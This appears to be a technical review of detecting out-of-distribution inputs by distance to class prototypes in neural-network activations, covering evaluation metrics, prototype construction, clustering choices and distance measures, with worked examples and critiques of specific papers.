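# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by distance to class prototypes in a neural network's activations

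## What the detector decides and how detectors are judged

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when an input to a machine-learning model is unlike the data the model was trained on. The usual setting is classification. An engineer trains a neural network on images from a fixed list of classes, such as ten kinds of animal and vehicle, then uses it where other images also appear. Images like those in the training data are in-distribution (ID). The network has no label for "none of these", so it assigns every other image to one of the ten classes. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace the problem to the closed-world assumption that test data come from the same distribution as training data. A food classifier built on this assumption labels a selfie as some dish. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution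 detection in 3D applications*, describe a driving system whose training data contain cars and pedestrians but no kangaroos.

A detector is a simpler device attached to the classifier. For each input, it either accepts the classifier's label or raises an alarm. The detector described here stores a few typical activation patterns for each class, called prototypes, and raises an alarm when a new input's pattern is too far from them.

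### What the output hides

A neural network computes in layers. Each unit in a layer turns the outputs of the layer before it into one number, and the list of those numbers for one input is the layer's activation vector, or its features. The last hidden layer, which feeds the final class scores, is the penultimate layer. In the notation of Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, a linear map takes the penultimate features $h$ to one raw score per class, the logits $l = Wh + b$. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities,

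$$p_c = \frac{e^{l_c}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}},$$

and the network predicts the class with the largest.

These probabilities sum to one whatever the input, so some class always gets the highest probability, often by a wide margin. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute this to the exponential, which turns a small lead in the logits into a large lead in probability. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave the top digit a probability of 91% on average. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, mention that a model with nothing crab-like in its training set may confidently label a picture of a crab "clapping".

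*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a theorem about networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Under a mild condition, if one multiplies almost any input by a larger and larger factor, the probability of some class tends to 1. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because it needs inputs without an upper limit and pixel values have one. Softmax probabilities still have some value for detecting OOD photographs. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reports an AUROC of 75% to 99% for them across datasets and architectures. AUROC is the chance that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random ID input, and guessing gives 50%.

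Still, the output discards information. Suppose a toy network has two classes, cat and dog, and three penultimate units. The cat logit equals the first unit, the dog logit equals the second, and the third unit affects neither. A typical cat produces the activations (8, 1, 0), which give logits of 8 and 1 and a cat probability of 99.9%. An unfamiliar object produces (8, 1, 9). Its logits and cat probability are the same, but its activation vector is at a distance of 9 from the typical cat's. The third unit's direction lies in what Wang and colleagues call the null space of the weight matrix, where movement changes the features but not the logits. A network with 512 penultimate features and ten classes has at least 502 independent directions of this kind. Softmax discards further information because it depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 3 and −4 also give a cat probability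 of 99.9%.

The loss matters in practice. Wang and colleagues used a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and scored each image only by the angle between its features and the directions used to compute the logits. On photographs of textures, this score reached an AUROC of 95.5%, outperforming the scores they computed from logits or probabilities. Scores of this sort did worse on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal pictures, which they attribute to such scores ignoring which class the input resembles. A prototype distance should avoid part of that weakness because it compares the whole activation vector with particular classes.

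Pearce and colleagues argue that unfamiliar inputs produce unusual activations because late layers respond to features that distinguish the training classes. An unrelated image contains few of those features, so its activations tend to be weaker or to occur in combinations that no training class produces. A detector that models where the training activations lie can catch such an input whenever it falls outside their clusters, whereas softmax confidence catches it only if it falls nearer to a boundary between classes than almost all training data do.

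They measured the difference by training ResNet-18, a common image network, on each of five datasets and using the other four as OOD. A softmax-based score averaged an AUROC of 88.4%, and a density model of the activations did modestly better at 92.6%. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to feature overlap, meaning OOD and ID inputs that land in the same place in activation space, though this assumes the density model fitted well. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the shortfall was 17.5 points. If overlap is the cause, no distance computed from the same activations can recover those points. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes the broader claim that the task is misspecified for supervised classifiers, with irreducible errors whether the detector uses features or logits.

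### The procedure in four steps

*A Novel Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection Approach for Spiking Neural Networks* (Martinez Seras, Del Ser and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure for networks whose units send discrete pulses, using pulse counts as the activation vector. The same steps work with ordinary activations.

1. Run training inputs through the finished network and record their activation vectors, class by class. The designer has to pick the layer and the number of examples, and decide whether "class" means the true label or the predicted one.
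2. Summarise each class's vectors as one or more prototypes. This calls for a way of grouping the vectors and a way of averaging within a group.
3. Run the new input through the network and take its distance to the nearest eligible prototype as its OOD score. Both the distance and the eligibility are open: the comparison may cover only the class the network predicts, or every class.
4. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. There may be one threshold for everything or one per class, and it may come from a simple percentile of ID scores or from a statistical model of extreme distances, as in the early open-set classifier OpenMax.

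With the predicted class $\hat{y}$, its prototypes $q_{\hat{y},m}$ and a distance $d$, the score in step 3 becomes

$$s(x) = \min_m \, d\big(h(x),\, q_{\hat{y},m}\big).$$

In the toy network, the unfamiliar object scores 9 against a single cat prototype at (8, 1, 0), so any threshold below 9 flags it as out-of-distribution.

The method doesn't change the network's weights, so it is a post-hoc detector. The main alternative is to change the training. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) describes a widely adopted version, in which developers show the network stand-in OOD samples during training and penalise confident predictions on them. This requires access to the training run and a guess about what the real OOD inputs will look like.

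### New classes and changed appearances

An input can be unfamiliar because its class was absent from training, which is called semantic shift, or because a known class has changed in appearance through lighting, weather, blur or artistic style, which is called covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as separate axes and illustrates them with a driving system that encounters a bicycle, which its training data never contained, and a familiar street at night. Some cases don't fit clearly into either category. Li and colleagues list vehicles with a large bullbar or a trailer, which are still vehicles but look like few in the training set.

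The prototype method is meant to catch semantic shift, as Martinez Seras and colleagues state explicitly. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, likewise counts a blurry photo of a dog as ID because the classifier should still label it a dog. Under that definition, flagging it as OOD is a mistake.

Distance doesn't indicate why an input is far away, and detectors' actual behaviour differs from their stated aim. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that existing methods relied heavily on covariate shift, so they easily mistook known classes in a new style for OOD. When Zhang and colleagues added such images to the ID side of the test, every current approach had serious trouble. Not everyone regards these alarms as errors. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes altered versions of ImageNet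 among the shifts its detector should find, and an operator whose classifier gets worse at night may well want to be alerted. An evaluation therefore has to specify beforehand whether such alarms count as correct detections or errors.

Researchers also sort OOD inputs by difficulty into near OOD, which closely resembles the training classes, and far OOD, which plainly does not. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near OOD because both show specific objects. Their far OOD sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery. *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's first version, separated the two by type of shift. Near sets differ from the training data only in their classes, while far sets also differ obviously in style. Differences in style may therefore explain much of a good far-OOD result.

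Studies draw the line between near and far OOD differently. For ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes make resemblance hard to judge, Zhang and colleagues assign datasets to the two groups by how well detectors do on them, so "near" means hard to detect. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier instead measure distances between datasets with a separate image-and-text model and form near, mid and far groups. They class the house-number images as mid for the two CIFAR sets but far for Tiny ImageNet. The distinction affects which detector to prefer. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes were strongest on near OOD, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the shift grew.

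### FPR95, AUROC and AUPR

Every detector of this kind computes a score for each input and flags the input as OOD if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more OOD inputs but also wrongly flags more ID ones. Comparing detectors therefore requires either a standard rule for setting the threshold or a metric that doesn't depend on one.

FPR95 is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when the tester sets its threshold to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. A lower FPR95 is better.

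AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input has a higher OOD score than a randomly chosen ID input. If two OOD inputs score 9 and 4 and two ID inputs score 5 and 3, the OOD input scores higher in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 75%.

AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how common OOD inputs are. When OOD is the class to find, precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. A random detector's AUPR is roughly the share of OOD inputs in the test set, so readers need that share to interpret an AUPR. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a text classifier on six news subjects and tested it with two others as OOD. AUROC was 92%. AUPR was 100% with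 ID as the class to find (chance is 95%) and 56% with OOD as the class to find (chance is 4.5%).

Papers differ on whether "positive" means ID or OOD. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, call ID inputs positive, as many papers do, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts as ID. The definition of FPR95 above follows this convention. Zhang and colleagues call OOD inputs positive, so their false positive rate is the share of ID inputs flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) also measures it on ID samples. Both quantities are called FPR95, but they are not interchangeable. AUROC is the same under either convention, provided the sign of the score is flipped along with the labels.

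None of the three measures directly gives the probability that a flagged input is OOD. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, and FPR95 is 25%.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| ID inputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

The detector raises 570 alarms, of which 75 (about 13%) are correct. A better FPR95 would help little at this threshold. Even with a perfect FPR95 of zero, only 100 of 595 alarms, or 17%, would be correct, because the threshold is set to flag 5% of ID inputs. If half of the 10,000 inputs were OOD, 94% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Martinez Seras and colleagues define the task with this even split. An operator who expects few OOD inputs needs a stricter threshold. FPR95 does not measure how many OOD inputs the detector would still catch there.

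### Detectors that read only the output

Three output-based detectors are the usual baselines. Maximum softmax probability, from Hendrycks and Gimpel, treats an input as suspicious when its top class probability is low. ODIN, from Liang and colleagues, first divides the logits by a temperature constant and shifts every pixel by a tiny step in the direction that raises the top probability. The step tends to raise it more for ID images, which widens the gap between ID and OOD scores. The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues' *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), skips the softmax and computes $E = -\log \sum_j e^{l_j}$ from the logits. Inputs with higher energy are more suspicious. In one of the paper's examples, an ID photograph and an OOD image of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

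Published gains over the first baseline need careful interpretation. ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on one CIFAR-10 network, with cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures as the OOD inputs. Liang and colleagues tuned its two settings on 1,000 held-out images from the same OOD set. A deployed detector would not have those images, though they report that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant. Liu and colleagues report that the energy score had an average FPR95 of 33% on CIFAR-10, against 51% for maximum softmax probability, but average AUROC rose by only one point. On the house-number images, FPR95 improved from 48% to 36%, while AUROC fell slightly from 91.9% to 91.0%.

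## Building class prototypes from training activations

Distance to a prototype helps detect out-of-distribution inputs only if the prototype lies where its class's activations are. Published detectors differ in which layer and training inputs they use, how many prototypes they build per class, and how they average the activations.

### The spike-count algorithm

Martinez-Seras, Del Ser and colleagues (2023), in *A novel Out-of-Distribution detection approach for Spiking Neural Networks*, the journal version of the spiking-network paper, describe one construction from start to finish. The activation vector counts each unit's pulses, called spikes, over one run of the network. For greyscale images a run lasts 50 time steps. If $s_{n,t}$ is 1 when unit $n$ fires at step $t$ and 0 when it doesn't, the entries of the vector are

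$$h_n(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{50} s_{n,t},$$

which are whole numbers from 0 to 50. Once training is over, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Draw 1,000 training inputs at random from each class.
2. Run them through the network and record the spike counts in the last hidden layer, which has between 100 and 300 units in the authors' networks.
3. Within each class, compute the L1 distance between every two vectors, meaning the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. With 1,000 vectors there are 499,500 pairs.
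4. Group the vectors of each class by agglomerative clustering.
5. In each cluster, take the median count of every unit. The list of medians is one prototype, which the authors call an archetype.

Agglomerative clustering starts with each vector in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. It stops at a chosen number of clusters, or when the closest two are further apart than a chosen limit. The user also needs a rule for measuring the distance between clusters with several members, such as the distance between their nearest members or the average distance over all pairs.

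Martinez-Seras and colleagues specify neither this rule nor the stopping point. They write that a class may span more than one cluster, depending on how much its spike counts vary, but they give no number and no method for finding one. Anyone reproducing their results has to look for the setting in their released code. The omission is serious because the number of prototypes can determine whether the detector catches an OOD input.

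Encoding images as spikes also adds some noise. Each pixel spikes at random at each time step, with a higher probability if it is brighter, so the same image produces different input spikes on every run and probably slightly different spike counts in the last hidden layer. Taking the median over many images removes most of this noise from the prototype, but the noise remains in a new input's vector, so even a very typical digit will usually lie some distance from its prototype.

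### Which layer to use

Class prototypes usually come from activations in the last hidden layer. Martinez-Seras and colleagues prefer late layers because they represent higher-level features and tend to have fewer units, which makes typical patterns easier to characterise. They do not use the output layer because training ties it to class probabilities.

In *Prototype Fusion*, Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier layers carry equally useful information. Lee and colleagues had already combined layers in a Mahalanobis-distance detector in 2018. *Prototype Fusion* combines them using one prototype per class at each chosen layer. It works on convolutional networks, whose layers each output a stack of feature maps. Each map is a grid that shows how strongly one visual pattern appears at each position in the image.

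The detector takes the outputs of the last three blocks of layers. In a standard ResNet-18 these contain 128, 256 and 512 maps. It averages each map over its grid, which leaves one number per map and discards the pattern's position. It then scales the resulting vector $z_\ell(x)$ at layer $\ell$ to length 1, giving $\tilde z_\ell(x)$, averages these vectors over the inputs of class $c$, and scales the average to length 1 again:

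$$p_{\ell,c} = \frac{\bar p_{\ell,c}}{\|\bar p_{\ell,c}\|_2}, \qquad \bar p_{\ell,c} = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \tilde z_\ell(x_i).$$

For a new input, the detector computes the cosine similarity to every class prototype in a layer. This is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and it equals 1 when they point the same way. The detector keeps the highest similarity in each layer, averages across layers with weights $w_\ell$, and subtracts the result from 1:

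$$s(x) = 1 - \frac{\sum_\ell w_\ell \,\max_c\, \tilde z_\ell(x)^\top p_{\ell,c}}{\sum_\ell w_\ell}.$$

With equal weights, an input whose best similarities are 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 scores 0.03, and one with 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 scores 0.15.

Gul and colleagues compared this with a version that used only the last block. The three-block version had a higher AUROC and a lower FPR95 when trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. They also tried giving the most weight to the earliest, middle or deepest block, but equal weights did best. This is a little surprising because the deepest block separated ID from OOD inputs best in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, where ID similarities stayed close to 1.0 while OOD similarities clustered at about 0.75 to 0.90 and drifted lower with depth. Equal weights could still do better if the earlier blocks detect OOD inputs that the deepest block misses.

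The results by dataset suggest which inputs those are. The AUROCs below (in per cent) compare Prototype Fusion with maximum softmax probability, the simplest output-based score.

| Trained on | OOD inputs | ResNet-18: Prototype Fusion | ResNet-18: softmax | DenseNet-100: Prototype Fusion | DenseNet-100: softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9 | 88.8 | 88.3 | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 98.9 | 93.6 | 98.7 | 93.5 |
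| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.5 | 75.6 | 67.6 | 75.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 95.5 | 72.9 | 96.3 | 79.8 |

The gains are large on house numbers, which are far OOD. On near OOD the method does worse than softmax in three of the four comparisons, once by eight points, possibly because earlier blocks respond to textures and edges, which differ between animals and house numbers but are much the same in the two CIFAR sets. The paper does not give separate near-OOD and far-OOD results for adding layers, so this explanation is a guess.

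The paper's summary figures make Prototype Fusion look somewhat better than its full results do. The abstract reports improvements of up to 4.41 points in AUROC and 13.58 in FPR95, but these are margins over NNGuide, a nearest-neighbour detector, on a network called RegNet trained on ImageNet. On the same network, ReAct, which caps unusually large activations, had an AUROC 3.5 points higher than Prototype Fusion's. On ResNet-50, also trained on ImageNet, Prototype Fusion had the lowest average FPR95, at 43.0%, but LaREx, which models the density of the features, had a higher average AUROC, 89.0% against 87.0%. Several competitors in that comparison had AUROCs far below the 50% expected from random guessing, including ReAct at 26.6%. They were probably set up incorrectly, so beating them is weak evidence for Prototype Fusion. For DenseNet-100 trained on CIFAR-100, the paper gives Prototype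 Fusion an average AUROC of 88.9%, but the average of the two results, 67.6% and 96.3%, is 82.0%.

Adding two or three earlier layers requires little overhead and looks worthwhile for a designer who expects mostly far OOD inputs. The case is much weaker for near OOD inputs.

### Which training inputs, and how many

Martinez-Seras and colleagues are inconsistent about which inputs they sample for each class. Their algorithm samples inputs of class $c$, which most readers would take to mean inputs with that label, but in the accompanying text they twice describe these as inputs that the network predicts to be in class $c$. The two samples differ whenever the network makes mistakes, and the accuracy of their networks ranged from 65% on CIFAR-10 to 98% on handwritten digits. If the 65% also held on the training images, the network would assign about 350 of every 1,000 images with a given label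 to another class.

Suppose the network mistakes some 4s for 9s. Sampling by label puts the vectors of these misclassified images in the sample for 4, although they probably lie near the vectors of the 9s. If the detector scores each input against its predicted class, they distort the prototypes for 4 with no benefit, because the detector will compare similar images with the prototypes for 9. Sampling by prediction puts them with the 9s, which matches how the detector will treat new images. However, a cluster of such mistakes can then get its own prototype near the boundary between classes, where an unfamiliar input may also land.

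A designer can avoid both problems by building prototypes only from inputs that the network classifies correctly. The prototypes then represent clear examples of each class. Misclassified ID inputs will tend to score higher, which adds false alarms by the usual definition, but an operator might want wrong labels flagged. Gul and colleagues group inputs by label. Neither team compares the alternatives, so using only correctly classified inputs is a sensible default that lacks experimental support.

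The choice matters less when a prototype is a median rather than a mean. A single extreme vector can move a mean arbitrarily far, but misplaced vectors can move a median that far only if they make up at least half of the cluster.

Martinez-Seras and colleagues use only a sample of the training inputs to reduce computation. Comparing all the roughly 6,000 training images of one handwritten digit with each other would require about 18 million distances instead of half a million. They do not test other sample sizes. Gul and colleagues vary the share of the training data from which they compute the class means. (They call this sample a calibration set, but that term is better kept for the separate inputs that set the threshold.) On CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose modestly until the share reached about 10%, or 500 images per class, and then levelled off. On CIFAR-100, most of the gain came by 5%, or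 25 images per class, with a peak near 25%. On ImageNet, the AUROC rose steadily up to about 25%, or roughly 320 images per class.

Diminishing returns are what one would expect for a mean. Let $V$ be the average squared distance of a class's vectors from their true mean $\mu$. The mean $\bar h$ of $n$ randomly drawn vectors then misses $\mu$ by

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar h - \mu\|_2^2 = \frac{V}{n}.$$

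With 25 inputs the prototype's expected squared error is 4% of $V$, and with 500 it is 0.2%, which is tiny compared with the spread of the class. Clustering needs larger samples because each prototype is computed from only part of the class. For example, a variant of a digit that makes up 1% of its class will contribute about 10 of 1,000 vectors.

### One prototype or several

A single average describes a class badly when the class's activations form separate groups. For example, in a layer with two units, the training vectors of a class B might form two crosses. One consists of (0,6), (1,6), (2,6), (1,5) and (1,7), centred on (1,6). The other has the same shape and is centred on (5,10). The mean of all ten vectors is (3,8), halfway between the groups, where there is no training vector.

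If an OOD input produces (3,8), its distance to the single prototype is 0, while the training vectors are at L1 distances of 3 to 5. Any threshold that accepts a class B training vector therefore also accepts the OOD input. The coordinate-wise median doesn't help, because it is also (3,8) under the usual convention of taking the midpoint of the two middle values.

With one prototype per group, at (1,6) and (5,10), every training vector is at most 1 from its nearest prototype, and the OOD input is 4 from both. Any threshold of at least 1 and less than 4 therefore accepts all the training vectors and flags the OOD input.

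Agglomerative clustering finds these groups easily. If the distance between two clusters is the L1 distance between their nearest members, the points in each cross merge at distance 1, while the two crosses are 6 apart. Stopping at any distance between 1 and 6 gives two clusters. Real activations seldom have such a clear gap, so the designer needs a rule for choosing the number of clusters.

One candidate is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which weighs how well a statistical model fits against how many parameters it uses. For a model with $k$ clusters it is

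$$\mathrm{BIC}(k) = N_k \ln n - 2 \ln \hat L_k,$$

where $N_k$ is the number of free parameters, $n$ the number of vectors and $\hat L_k$ the highest likelihood the model can give them. Lower is better. For class B, one circular Gaussian has 3 parameters and a BIC of about 93. Two circular Gaussians have 7 parameters and a BIC of about 68, so the better fit easily justifies the second cluster.

Another candidate is the silhouette score, which compares each vector's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score requires at least two clusters, so a designer who applies it within a class cannot use it to determine that one prototype is enough.

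In *Calculating the Credibility of Test Samples at Inference*, Lehmann and Ebner cluster all the classes together, so using the silhouette score does no harm. At each layer they compress the training activations to two dimensions and group them with k-means, an algorithm that alternates between assigning each vector to the nearest cluster mean and recomputing the means. They try several numbers of clusters close to the number of classes, for example from five below to five above, and keep the number with the best silhouette score. They then record which classes occur in each cluster, ignoring any class whose share is below a small cut-off.

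A new input falls into one cluster at each layer. If no class occurs in all of those clusters, the detector gives the input a credibility of zero. Otherwise, it computes a credibility for each class that does, based on how often held-out inputs of that class fell into the same clusters, and keeps the highest. Later layers count for more because their clusters are purer. In the final layer, typically at least 90% of a cluster belongs to one class.

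Disagreement between layers is thus the main evidence that an input is OOD. Prototype Fusion ignores this disagreement because it picks the best class separately in each layer, so an input that resembles a cat in one block and a lorry in the next can still get a low OOD score. Lehmann and Ebner's detector, however, does not use the distance to the cluster, and it assigns every input to some cluster, however far away the input is.

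The prototype detector took about 24 seconds to process the handwritten-digit test set and about 150 seconds for CIFAR-10. Deep k-nearest neighbours, which looks up the most similar training inputs at every layer, took 304 and 681 seconds. The prototype detector's credibility scores were less impressive. With a cut-off of 1%, average credibility was 0.84 for CIFAR-10 test images and 0.57 for house numbers. With a cut-off of 10%, the averages fell to 0.35 and 0.15, compared with 0.53 and 0.22 for the nearest-neighbour method. Without AUROC or FPR95, we can't tell from these averages how much the scores of ID and OOD inputs overlap.

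Storing and searching every training activation takes memory and time, which is a good reason to summarise them. If every training vector became its own prototype, the detector would be a nearest-neighbour detector. Using fewer prototypes makes it faster and less sensitive to stray training vectors, but may place some prototypes in empty regions such as (3,8).

### When one mean is enough

Neural collapse may explain why many detectors work with a single mean per class. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, keeps falling as the network grows more confident, even after the network classifies every training input correctly. If training continues well beyond that point, neural collapse tends to occur: the penultimate-layer features of each class move closer to their class mean, and the class means move apart until every pair forms the same angle, measured from the average of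 all the class means. With $C$ classes, the cosine of that angle approaches $-1/(C-1)$, or about −0.11 for ten classes.

In the limit, all training vectors of a class sit at the same point. The class's mean and median both equal that point, and any clustering of the class returns only copies of it. Class B's two crosses would have merged, so a single prototype at that point would describe all ten vectors.

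Real networks only approach this limit, and they come closest on training inputs in the last hidden layer. New ID inputs scatter more widely, and earlier layers usually keep more of the variation within a class. Gul and colleagues present their multi-layer method as a way to use the geometry that appears before full collapse. They also cite work by Harun and colleagues in which the degree of collapse involves a trade-off between detecting OOD inputs and generalising to them. More collapse is therefore not always better, and over-compressed features can make OOD inputs harder to detect.

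The spiking networks are unlikely to be close to neural collapse. Martinez-Seras and colleagues trained their greyscale models for five passes through the data, and many still misclassified more than a tenth of images, so several prototypes per class make sense for these networks. For a network trained for hundreds of passes, one mean per class is a reasonable starting point. Designers can check whether one is enough by comparing the spread within each class with the distances between class means, or by computing the BIC for one, two and more clusters on the network's own features.

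### Matching the average to the distance

When a cluster does have some spread, its best centre depends on how the detector will measure distance. Let a cluster contain the vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$, and suppose the detector uses squared Euclidean distance. The natural prototype $q$ is the one that minimises the total distance to the cluster's members,

$$F(q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|h_i - q\|_2^2.$$

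The gradient is $-2\sum_i (h_i - q)$, which is zero only when $q$ is the mean. Since $F$ is bowl-shaped, this is the minimum. (For unsquared Euclidean distance the minimiser is a different point, the geometric median, though designers commonly use the mean there too.)

The total L1 distance splits into a separate sum for each unit $j$:

$$G(q) = \sum_j \sum_{i=1}^{n} |h_{i,j} - q_j|.$$

If $q_j$ increases by a tiny amount, it moves away from every value below it and towards every value above it by that amount. The sum therefore falls while more values lie above $q_j$ than below it, and rises when more values lie below. It is lowest at the median, where the number of values on each side is equal. With an even number of values, any point between the middle two gives the same minimum.

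Suppose one unit's spike counts for five inputs are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 28. The median is 3 and the mean is 8.

| Prototype entry | Total absolute difference | Total squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| Median, 3 | 27 | 627 |
| Mean, 8 | 40 | 502 |

A prototype entry of 8 is far from all five inputs, so the one unusual input would increase the L1 distance between the prototype and the other four. The spike-count detector measures L1 distance and builds its prototypes from medians, which suit that distance because the median minimizes the sum of absolute differences from a set of values.

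Prototype Fusion's method of building prototypes also matches its use of cosine similarity. The total cosine similarity between a unit-length prototype $p$ and the scaled vectors is $\sum_i \tilde z_i^\top p = \big(\sum_i \tilde z_i\big)^\top p$. This is largest when $p$ points in the direction of their sum, and scaling their average to length 1 gives that prototype.

Using the average that matches the distance measure minimizes the training inputs' total score, but it doesn't guarantee the best detector. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs depends on the highest-scoring few per cent, which may lie closer to some other centre. Medians can also lose features when activations are sparse. If a unit fires for only 40% of a cluster's inputs, its median count is zero, so the prototype omits the feature those inputs share. Splitting the cluster may recover it.

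### Prototypes learned during training

All the prototypes so far come from a trained network. Another approach makes them part of the model, so that training adjusts the features and the prototypes together. The features can then form groups suited to measuring distance, but the developer can no longer add the detector to an existing network without retraining it.

Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues (2025), in *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, build such a model around an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short vector and then reconstructs the image from it. The prototypes are points in the compressed space. To classify an image, the model finds the Euclidean distance $d_k$ to the nearest prototype of each class $k$ and turns it into a logit,

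$$l_k = -\left(\frac{d_k}{\alpha}\right)^{\beta}.$$

The authors set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 2, which gives $l_k = -d_k^2/4$. The slope of this function is $-d_k/2$, so the pull towards a prototype weakens as a vector approaches it. The authors intended this, because the model could not reconstruct the differences between images of a class if they all collapsed onto one point. The training loss confines each class to a region around its prototype but lets its images vary within that region.

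Their OOD score combines reconstruction error with a measure based on distances to all the prototypes. They expected this measure to beat distance to the nearest prototype because OOD inputs often land between classes, as CIFAR-100 images did in a plot of the compressed space of a model trained on CIFAR-10. The model allows several prototypes per class, with a loss term that keeps them apart, but using more than one brought no improvement, so they used one throughout.

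The results depend heavily on the dataset. On handwritten digits the AUROC was 99.9% for near OOD and 100% for far OOD, the best of the methods compared. On CIFAR-100 it was 65.3% and 74.2%, while a nearest-neighbour detector on an ordinary classifier reached 79.9% and 82.2%. The gap in classification accuracy was larger. The model labelled 48.8% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, against 77.1% for the ordinary classifier. The method does let the developer turn each prototype back into a picture and inspect it, but the pictures are not very informative for varied datasets such as CIFAR-10.

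In *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) are concerned that existing methods give every class the same number of prototypes, however varied the class is. They examined PALM, an earlier method that learns several prototypes per class, with six for each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. They counted a collision when two prototypes of different classes had a cosine similarity above 0.99, and found 55 colliding pairs, involving 9.17% of all the prototypes. Leopards and tigers were among the classes whose prototypes collided. A collision makes the two classes hard to tell apart. It is less clear whether it also makes the detector accept more OOD inputs, since two prototypes in the same place cover no more space than one.

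Their remedy, APEX, chooses the number of clusters separately for each class before training. It passes the class's training images through DINOv2, a large pre-trained image model, fits mixtures of Gaussians to the features, and picks the number of clusters with the lowest BIC. This number therefore reflects the variety in the class's DINOv2 features, which may differ from the variety in the features the new network learns.

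Training then draws each image's features towards the prototypes of its class. The method can divide an image among several prototypes, in proportions it recalculates for every batch. Each prototype moves gradually towards the features assigned to it. A second loss term pulls prototypes of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. This term is undefined for a class with a single prototype, because it takes the logarithm of a sum over the class's other prototypes, which is then zero. The published formula therefore needs at least two prototypes per class or a special case.

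In its final OOD score, APEX uses these prototypes only to scale distances. It measures the Mahalanobis distance from the new input's features to a single mean for each class, then divides it by a factor that grows with the number and quality of that class's prototypes. A prototype is high quality if it is close to its own images and far from other classes. A class with two well-separated groups would still have its mean in the gap between them, unless training had already brought the groups together.

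## Measuring the distance to a prototype

With its prototypes in place, a detector still needs a formula for how far a new activation vector $h$ lies from a prototype $q$. In a layer with $D$ units, the four usual choices are L1, Euclidean, cosine and squared Mahalanobis distance:

$$d_1 = \sum_{j=1}^{D} |h_j - q_j|, \qquad d_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{D} (h_j - q_j)^2},$$

$$d_{\cos} = 1 - \frac{h^\top q}{\|h\|_2\,\|q\|_2}, \qquad d_M^2 = (h-q)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-q).$$

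Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training features around their prototypes. Its diagonal entries are the units' variances, and its other entries measure how pairs of units vary together.

### What each distance assumes

L1 and Euclidean distance both give a deviation of a given size the same weight in every unit, whether the unit normally varies a lot or hardly at all. L1 distance is the sum of the absolute deviations, while Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives large deviations more influence. Suppose one input deviates from the prototype by 9 in a single unit, and another deviates by 1 in each of 16 units. Their L1 distances are 9 and 16, but their Euclidean distances are 9 and 4. L1 distance is therefore better at detecting inputs that deviate slightly in many units, and Euclidean distance is better at detecting a few large deviations.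 ID inputs also sometimes produce an extreme value in one unit, and this is less likely to cause a false alarm with L1 distance.

Cosine distance depends only on direction. It assumes that the relative strengths of the units identify a class and that their overall strength doesn't matter. For vectors scaled to length 1, written $\tilde h$ and $\tilde q$, it is equivalent to Euclidean distance:

$$\|\tilde h - \tilde q\|_2^2 = \|\tilde h\|_2^2 + \|\tilde q\|_2^2 - 2\,\tilde h^\top \tilde q = 2 - 2\cos\theta,$$

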